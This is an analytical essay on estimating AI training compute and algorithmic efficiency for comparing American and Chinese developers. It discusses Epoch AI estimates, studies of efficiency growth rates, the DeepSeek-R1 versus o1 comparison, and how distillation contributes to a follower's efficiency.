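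Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training a much better use of compute, and OpenAI applied them to a smaller model. Doing the same at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more post-training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Meanwhile, its spending on R&D compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who tracked only final training runs would have seen a decrease in compute and missed this growth.

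Published figures leave it unclear whether GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 had the larger training run. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as its later figure for GPT-5. But the article on GPT-5 puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 only slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4, which suggests a run several times larger than the benchmark estimate.

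Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the results to adjust it. Each token in those attempts takes about 2N operations to generate, whether or not the developer then trains on it, so a count based on training tokens leaves out some of the compute. Chip-hours are a poor guide too, because chips run far below their peak speed while generating text. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation in this phase, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about it. Reinforcement learning once used so little compute that estimates could ignore it. But by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, its compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

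When a large model generates synthetic data to train a small one, the small model's compute total could include the large model's training, only the compute that generated the data, or neither. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The choice can leave a lot of compute out of a total. DeepSeek's published total for V3, for example, includes only 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, 0.2% of the whole. That stage used reasoning data from DeepSeek's R1 models, but the total excludes the compute used to train them.

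Like OpenAI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their R&D compute outside final runs, on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The periods differ slightly and the error bars are wide, especially for MiniMax, where a single video model accounts for about 40% of the final-run total. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute but only about 15 times as much on final runs, so comparing only their final runs would understate OpenAI's advantage in R&D compute by more than half.

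A country's largest training run may not produce its best model. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are among the largest runs with any public estimate, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, but Epoch AI considers them "probably also inefficient for their size". On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results, Grok 4 scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150, though Grok 4 took an estimated 7.6 times as much compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months after Grok 4, scores 146 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. All three scores have overlapping margins of error. Grok is an extreme case, but the most capable models have generally not been the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total, while most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

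### How much error to allow

When a developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, an error factor of 1.5 either way is reasonable for pre-training compute. That allows for different counting conventions and a modest misstatement of the token count. For an estimate of all training compute, the factor of 3 in Epoch AI's Confident grade is safer, because developers rarely report how much reinforcement learning they did.

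For an undisclosed run, a factor of 10 is reasonable if there is some independent evidence of cost or hardware. If the estimate rests only on benchmark scores or comparisons with other models, the analyst should start from a factor of 31 and use chip counts to rule out the extremes.

Chinese developers publish more about their models, so most of the error in a comparison comes from the American estimate. Suppose an undisclosed American run seems to be ten times the size of a disclosed Chinese one, with error factors of 10 for the American estimate and 3 for the Chinese one. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from slightly below 1 to about 130.

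## Estimating how fast algorithms and data save compute

Algorithmic efficiency, the A in E = A × C, is harder to estimate than training compute because developers do not publish it and chip counts can't be used to bound it. Researchers usually estimate its growth rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Recent central estimates range from about 2 to 60. Over two years, with training compute held fixed, a rate of 3 multiplies effective compute by 9, while a rate of 20 multiplies it by 400.

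### Following the least compute that reaches a fixed level

One method is to measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. The analyst picks a level, such as a score of 40 on a set of benchmarks, and lists the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute. The analyst then keeps the first model and each later one that used less compute than every model before it, plots the logarithm of their compute against release date, and draws a line through the points. The slope gives the rate of decline.

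In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher used scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The median saving across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement was close to 60-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

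The slopes behind these averages vary enormously. At a score of 50 the rate was about 2, based on only two models, and at a score of 45 it was nearly 30,000. One reason is that the method assumes the first model to reach a score shows what the best methods of the time could do. If its developer wasted compute, the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and, by the paper's figures, a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

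Grok 4 has the same effect in Scher's data. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the rate at a score of 50 jumped from 2 to more than 10¹⁶. This did not affect the headline figure, because Scher gave scores of 50 and above no weight in the average. But a commenter objected that two other models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, did affect it. The commenter argued that their developers had made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute, so they were easier to match than GPT or Claude. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but pointed out that the change was still large given that it probably came from one data point, Grok 3.

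Scher also recalculated each slope after removing one model at a time. At a score of 30, the rate stayed between 14 and 26, but at a score of 40 it ranged from under 9 to about 17,000. The median is therefore much more trustworthy than any single slope.

Errors in the compute estimates are another problem. The method always selects the model with the lowest estimated compute, so if analysts underestimate a model's compute, that model will tend to set the trend. Scher's early results were around 200-fold a year until Scher corrected mistaken compute figures for a couple of small models.

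As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which works out to a roughly 40-fold saving in training compute per year. But the newer model also writes much longer answers, so running it uses up part of the compute that Alibaba saved in training.

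Scher calls all this "catch-up" progress. A later developer knows the goal is achievable and can often train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. The rate therefore fairly describes how quickly followers can reproduce an existing capability, but it probably overstates how quickly the leaders' own methods improve.

### Fitting a statistical model

Each of Scher's lines passes through at most eight AI models. A statistical model can use data from many more, but the analyst has to assume how compute, date and capability are related.

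The best-known example is the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in which effective parameters and data grow exponentially with the date. According to Tadepalli, it covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The required compute therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The original 95% interval for the halving time, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, means a factor between 1.8 and 6.3 a year. A later calculation with updated data, which Epoch AI quotes, widened that range to between 1.5 and 64. The study's data end in 2023 and leave out post-training, but analysts still cite the figure of 3 as if it were current.

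For their 2025 study, Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on a single capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

S = k ln C + b

where S is a model's capability score, C is its training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

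Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. The data included three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Data from the Llama 2 family alone give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4, while data from Llama 3.1 alone give a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20. When k is low, extra compute raises the score only a little, so better methods have to account for more of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different and were suspicious of its result, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

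Other ways of analysing the same data gave different rates. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7, and an ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20. Applying the lowest-compute model method to ten bands of capability gave rates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. Compute has grown as methods have improved, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them raised the scores.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different measure of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found that the time horizon rises with training compute to the power of about 0.454. The rest is a subtraction, which rounded numbers can illustrate:

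1. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, so it grew 3.3-fold a year.
2. With unchanged methods, that would have required compute to grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold a year.
3. Training compute actually grew about 4.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 for better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues' own calculation, on slightly different data, gives 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Here too, the result depends heavily on the exponent. The same steps would give 6.6 with an exponent of 0.35 and 1.6 with an exponent of 0.6. They advise caution because the exponent comes from only two model families. They also left Chinese models out of the growth rates, so the figure describes only one side of the comparison between the United States and China.

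Developers may train specifically for benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is in any estimate based on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

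### Retraining models with and without an innovation

Both methods above rely on whatever models developers happened to release. Researchers can instead run an experiment in which they train one model with an innovation and another without it, then compare the compute each needs to reach the same performance. They have to assume that a gain measured in a small, cheap model also holds in a large one.

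*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a series of such experiments. Gundlach and colleagues started from a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the number DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error on held-out text. Moving a normalisation step from after each layer to before it saved the most, reducing compute by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions by a factor of 1.44. Changing how the learning rate varied during training made almost no difference.

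Multiplying gains like these overstates their combined effect. For four components introduced after 2017, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but changing all four together gave a gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than it did in the Model T, so anyone who judged engines by this test would overrate the modern one. For the same reason, multiplying the gains reported for innovations in published papers will overestimate A.

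The most important comparison is with the LSTM, the type of network that many language models used before the Transformer. At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Including estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, almost 300 times as large.

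### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer's advantage depends on the size of the run. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easily reached level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. The fitted curves imply that the LSTM needs roughly a hundred times as much compute to reach the lower error as the higher one. Epoch AI's article gives slightly different figures of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, evidently from an earlier version of the study.

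The fitted curves show how the gain grows. The reducible part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives a gain of

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

where C is the compute that the LSTM uses. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. The later improvements to the Transformer behaved differently. Removing four of them together changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so their combined gain is nearly the same at every scale tested.

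The study found one other gain that depends on scale, which came from correcting how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under a 2020 rule named after Jared Kaplan, developers put too much of any extra compute into larger models. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, they increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The gain from switching to the newer rule grows with the size of the run.

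Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Innovations whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The earlier version of the study had a total of 6,930, which Tadepalli still uses. Either total makes up most of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of what looked like steady invention came from developers applying two old ideas to larger models.

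The weak point is the extrapolation from experiments that stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs at least four orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI's article extends the same curves to 10²³ FLOP, five orders beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the difference between the two exponents. Making that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, changes the total from a factor of 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The annual rate varies less, from a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 a year over the 11 years.

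The curves fit the data closely, so statistical noise is a smaller concern than tuning and extrapolation. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the difference between the exponents. Extrapolating from small models has also misled the field before. Later researchers traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to the small size of the models behind it.

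If gains depend on scale, the choice of reference method changes the growth rate of A as well as its level. Gundlach and colleagues compare the same series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with two reference methods. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

The size of a lead between two developers also depends on the reference method. Suppose that both use Transformers and one has 3.5 times the training compute of the other, which is Parrack's ratio for the leading American and Chinese labs. The lead is 3.5 when measured in Transformer compute, but 3.5^(0.093/0.067), or about 5.7, when measured in the compute that an LSTM would need. This is because switching from LSTMs to Transformers multiplies effective compute by 1.6 times as much for the larger developer as for the smaller one. The ratio of their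 effective compute therefore means little unless the analyst says which method it refers to.

Scale dependence could also make good ideas harder to find. Epoch AI's article cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Presumably, others look bad in small experiments and work in large ones. A developer with few chips may therefore adopt the wrong ideas and overlook the right ones, unless it can copy methods that a rival with more chips has already tested. If so, export controls on chips reduce A as well as C, and an analyst who treats the two as independent will underestimate the gap. It is unclear how strong this effect is today, because the study covers no innovations after 2023.

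### Assuming that every developer is equally efficient

A trend that depends only on the date gives every developer the same A. An analyst who uses such a trend for both sides of a comparison therefore assumes that their A doesn't differ, though whether it does is one of the main questions.

The assumption can also bias the rate. If the developers with the largest runs also have the best methods, some of the gains from those methods will look like gains from compute, making the estimate of k too high and the rate too low. But developers with little compute may release only their unusually efficient models, which would make small runs look better than they should and bias both estimates in the opposite direction. According to an Epoch AI article by Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found.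 Ho, who led that study, calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

Real differences in efficiency between developers seem to be large. If Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are right, OpenAI's methods were more than seven times as efficient as xAI's in the same summer. That gap equals nearly two years of progress if efficiency triples each year, or almost eleven months if it grows tenfold each year. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the two developers are unlikely to have been equally efficient.

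It is possible to estimate the efficiency of each developer separately. In the formula S = k ln C + b, each developer can have its own b, and the ratio of their efficiencies is

A₁/A₂ = exp((b₁ − b₂)/k)

Suppose two developers train models with the same compute and one model scores 0.3 units higher, which is about half a year of progress at the frontier. The developer of the higher-scoring model is 4.5 times as efficient if k = 0.20, the value from Llama 2, and 12 times as efficient if k = 0.12, the value from Llama 3.1. The calculation also requires the training compute of both models, which the leading American developers do not publish.

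### Algorithms or data

Of these methods, only retraining can separate better algorithms from better data. The distinction matters for a lead because algorithms and data spread differently. A rival can learn about a new architecture from a paper but cannot obtain a private set of expert-written examples that way, though it may recover part of their value by training on the leader's outputs.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the efficiency gain has come from data. As Epoch AI summarises the argument, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, and their designs do not differ nearly enough to explain that. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions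 of dollars on data, which they would be unlikely to do if it did not improve their models. One supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Direct comparisons of datasets suggest a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study whose authors reported a tenfold gain from their own dataset, but most of the older web datasets they compared were within a factor of three of one another. Anson Ho also notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. On the other hand, capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

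Steven Byrnes is more sceptical about the headline rates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Byrnes uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to argue that the rate of 3 is mostly an artefact. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built larger models, a study that measured progress from the LSTM would still record better algorithms every year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

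Byrnes also questions Amodei's guess, from January 2025, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. That would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes doesn't find credible. This seems a little unfair, since Amodei gave a rate of only 1.68-fold a year for 2020 and said it had probably risen. The point about double counting is stronger. Suppose a developer buys more chips, network problems cut their utilisation from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an analyst who calculates C from chips, time and utilisation has already included that gain, and would count it twice by also including it in A.

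The small language model nanochat gives a rough sense of the proportions. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
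| Better data | 8 |

A includes only the savings from algorithms and data, because the other two savings do not reduce the number of operations. Together, algorithms and data reduce compute by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 a year, while the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Byrnes says that these factors are guesses and that the subject is outside his expertise. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, so if gains grow with scale, the rate for the largest runs should be higher.

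### Comparing the estimates

In one of two recent attempts to combine the evidence, Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training, including post-training. Most of the studies capture post-training poorly, even though early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Ho adds that the guess might be different on another day.

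Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, takes a weighted average of four estimates on a logarithmic scale. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 3.2, based on the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The 2024 study of language models (2.7), a study of image recognition (2.5) and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale (1.1) each get a sixth. The average is a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 7.5.

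This figure is lower than Ho's partly because Tadepalli is estimating how fast AI systems become cheaper to run, as an input to a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself, and uses the training studies only as a cross-check. The average also leaves out the higher estimates from 2025. The weights are a matter of judgement, and without the scale-independent entry the result would be 3.0. The 2.5 figure needs adjusting for these issues before it is used as the growth rate of A for training.

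| Source | Method | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, updated data) |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Least compute at a fixed level | 16 (median); overall guess 20 | 2–200 (80%, for the guess) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, k from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
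| Same study | Least compute at a fixed level | 10 | 2–400 (across levels) |
| Same study | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 (exponent gap ±25%) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement, all training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Weighted average, mainly running costs | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |

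The narrow interval for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only one source of error, so it is not evidence that their figure is more certain than the others.

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The low rates mostly describe pre-training or the core algorithm, while the high ones include data, distillation and some post-training. A catch-up rate like Scher's is more relevant for a follower that can train on the leader's outputs. For a leading developer's own progress, a central rate between 3 and 10 times a year seems reasonable, with Ho's interval of 2 to 50 around it. If a rival's methods are six months behind, that interval implies that the leader's methods are between 1.4 and 7 times as efficient.

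## Inferring efficiency gains that a rival keeps secret

Rates of progress estimated from public models miss discoveries that developers have not revealed. The leading American developers once described their training methods in papers, but they now keep most of those methods secret. Hidden efficiency means a developer's efficiency gains that outsiders have not observed. These gains are part of A, the algorithmic efficiency in E = A × C, and outsiders can only infer them.

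### How much a few unseen gains can add

Amodei gave a rough idea in January 2025 of how often such gains occur. Every leading company regularly finds improvements that save compute. Most are small, worth a factor of about 1.2, some are worth about 2, and every once in a while one is worth about 10. Suppose a developer has three small gains, one medium one and one large one that its rival lacks:

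1.2³ × 2 × 10 ≈ 35

Most of this comes from the large gain. Without it the product is about 3.5, which is also Parrack's estimate of the compute ratio between the leading American and Chinese labs. Four fairly ordinary discoveries could cancel that lead if the Chinese lab had made them, or turn it into a twelvefold lead if the American lab had.

The real effect is probably smaller. Retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues showed that gains overlap. Amodei also counts better use of the hardware, which belongs in the estimate of C. And the rival makes its own discoveries, so only gains the two sides don't share affect the ratio.

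Rare large gains make the error lopsided, so a single "plus or minus" figure describes it badly. If each of two developers independently has a 10% chance of holding a secret tenfold gain, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them has it. An estimate that ignores secret gains would then be wrong by a factor of ten. Otherwise, secret gains would cause no error in the estimate.

Developers with the most compute are probably more likely to find the large gains. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests of known improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer and some of its derivatives cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only in large runs. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, seemed to offer little in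 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory. The 2025 tests used only one small model, however, so the division between improvements that help at any scale and those that help only in large runs relies heavily on past papers.

### Efficiency as a residual

The usual way to infer a developer's efficiency is to treat it as whatever compute cannot explain:

1. Take the model's observed capability and find how much compute a reference method would need to match it. This is E.
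2. Estimate C, the compute that the developer actually used.
3. Divide E by C and call the result A.

Suppose the reference method would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a developer's model, and an analyst estimates that the developer used 3 × 10²⁴. The analyst infers that the developer's methods are 10 times as efficient as the reference method. If the developer really used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure is 3.3, and if it used 10²⁴, the true figure is 30. A threefold error in the compute estimate therefore produces a threefold error in the efficiency estimate, in the opposite direction. For undisclosed runs, the compute estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and so can the inferred efficiency.

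The error doesn't change the estimate of that one model's effective compute, because A × C equals 3 × 10²⁵ whatever the analyst assumed. It matters when the analyst applies A to a different run, which is a usual step in forecasting a lead. If the analyst estimates from chip counts that the developer's next model will use 10²⁶ FLOP, its effective compute could be anything from 3.3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷.

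Other things besides better methods also end up in the residual:

inferred A = true A × distillation × benchmark tuning × (true C / estimated C)

Distillation here is the factor by which training on a stronger model's outputs reduces the compute needed, and benchmark tuning is the factor by which training for particular tests inflates E. If the 0.12-unit difference that Ho, Denain and colleagues found between reported and unreported benchmarks came from tuning, it would look like an efficiency gain of exp(0.12/0.168), or about 2. Multiplied by a threefold saving from distillation and a factor of 1.7 from underestimated compute, this would give an inferred efficiency of about 10 for a developer whose methods are no better than the reference.

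Benchmark scores and a compute estimate cannot separate these factors. The best-known efficiency surprise so far shows how much the missing information matters.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had similar results, and let anyone download its weights. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that some people took R1 as proof that efficient methods had undermined American chip controls, which assume that a leading developer needs a huge amount of advanced hardware.

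Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, a ratio of ten. The R1 figure is fairly solid because DeepSeek published the size and token count of V3, the model it built R1 on. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". For that figure, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute. The error factor of 31 for a Speculative estimate would put the ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 310. R1 probably took less compute than o1, but the published evidence is not enough to be sure.

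Even a real tenfold cost saving would not show that DeepSeek had unusually good methods. Amodei assumed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model trained roughly a year after GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, so he considered a cost eight times lower "totally normal". A tenfold saving would then leave a factor of only 1.25 unexplained. Someone who thinks that V3 was as good as GPT-4o and that efficiency triples each year would be left with a factor of 3.3. Both sets of assumptions are within the range of published estimates.

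The estimate also depends on which model V3 is compared with. Josephson compares V3's 2.8 million chip-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used, on slightly better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is an elevenfold difference, but Llama 3.1 405B may have been inefficient for its time, in which case much of the difference reflects Meta's methods rather than DeepSeek's.

The headline cost of R1, $6 million, also misled people about DeepSeek's resources, because it covered only the training run for V3. The AI Futures Project cites later analysis that put the real cost at around $1.6 billion, which must include far more than one run. Amodei mentions reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, perhaps a half to a third of what a major American developer had. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek also ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia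 chip, and its founder said that the chip embargo was still its main constraint. Even so, DeepSeek had enough chips to run many experiments before V3's training run.

The R1 case did show that a rival can reproduce a major new method within months. The timing helped, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. Amodei thinks making R1 was probably very cheap once DeepSeek had V3. But V3 contained real innovations, such as better handling of the memory a model uses to keep track of earlier text. DeepSeek published these, so they did not stay secret for long.

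R1 did not show that DeepSeek's methods were better than OpenAI's in January 2025. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and nobody outside the company knew what it had learned since. The AI Futures Project reports that Western models released at about the same time as R1 offered better performance for their price. R1's efficiency may also have come partly from other companies' models. Amodei set this possibility aside by taking DeepSeek's account of its training at face value.

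### What distillation adds to a follower's efficiency

In the original form of distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. A rival can rarely see those probabilities, but it can pay to use the teacher and train on its answers, which people now also call distillation.

Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. That is about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and says that MiniMax alone collected over 10 million exchanges. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would come to 100 billion tokens.

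Epoch AI lists the results for the Qwen models alongside R1 itself. AIME and MATH consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA of difficult science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
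| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps nearly all of R1's score on MATH but loses almost a third of it on GPQA. An analyst who inferred efficiency from MATH would estimate a reduction in pre-training compute of several orders of magnitude, while one who used GPQA would estimate a severalfold reduction.

Other evidence points to the lower figure. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens, which may not translate exactly into the same reduction in compute. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. Distilled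 models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their developers targeted, and a model probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings.

The saving from distillation would shrink if the leader stopped selling access to its best models. Distillation is one of several American contributions that tilmanr and Schaeffer want analysts to separate from what Chinese developers can do alone. Their list also includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

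Nobody has good figures for that division. Epoch AI describes attempts to trace models' ancestry from the words and phrases they overuse. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and it is unsure how much weight this kind of evidence deserves. The essay *America First* argues that slowing American models might be enough to slow Chinese ones, but it calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

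### Prices, publications, staff and replication times

Prices give some independent evidence of efficiency. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. That means the price fell about 6.3-fold a year for at least equal quality. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins can lower prices too, so the fall does not measure A directly. Steady prices are even weaker evidence that efficiency has not improved, because a developer that finds a way to save compute can leave its prices alone and train a more capable model, which Amodei says is what companies normally do. Serving speed is similarly ambiguous evidence of efficiency.

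Open weights and technical reports are more informative. They reveal a model's architecture and sometimes the developer's techniques for using chips efficiently, but they usually leave out the training data. Chinese developers publish more than the leading American ones, although Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Outsiders therefore know Chinese methods better than American ones, and some of the Chinese efficiency they observe comes from distillation. Both facts suggest that public evidence understates the American lead in methods, though by how much is unclear.

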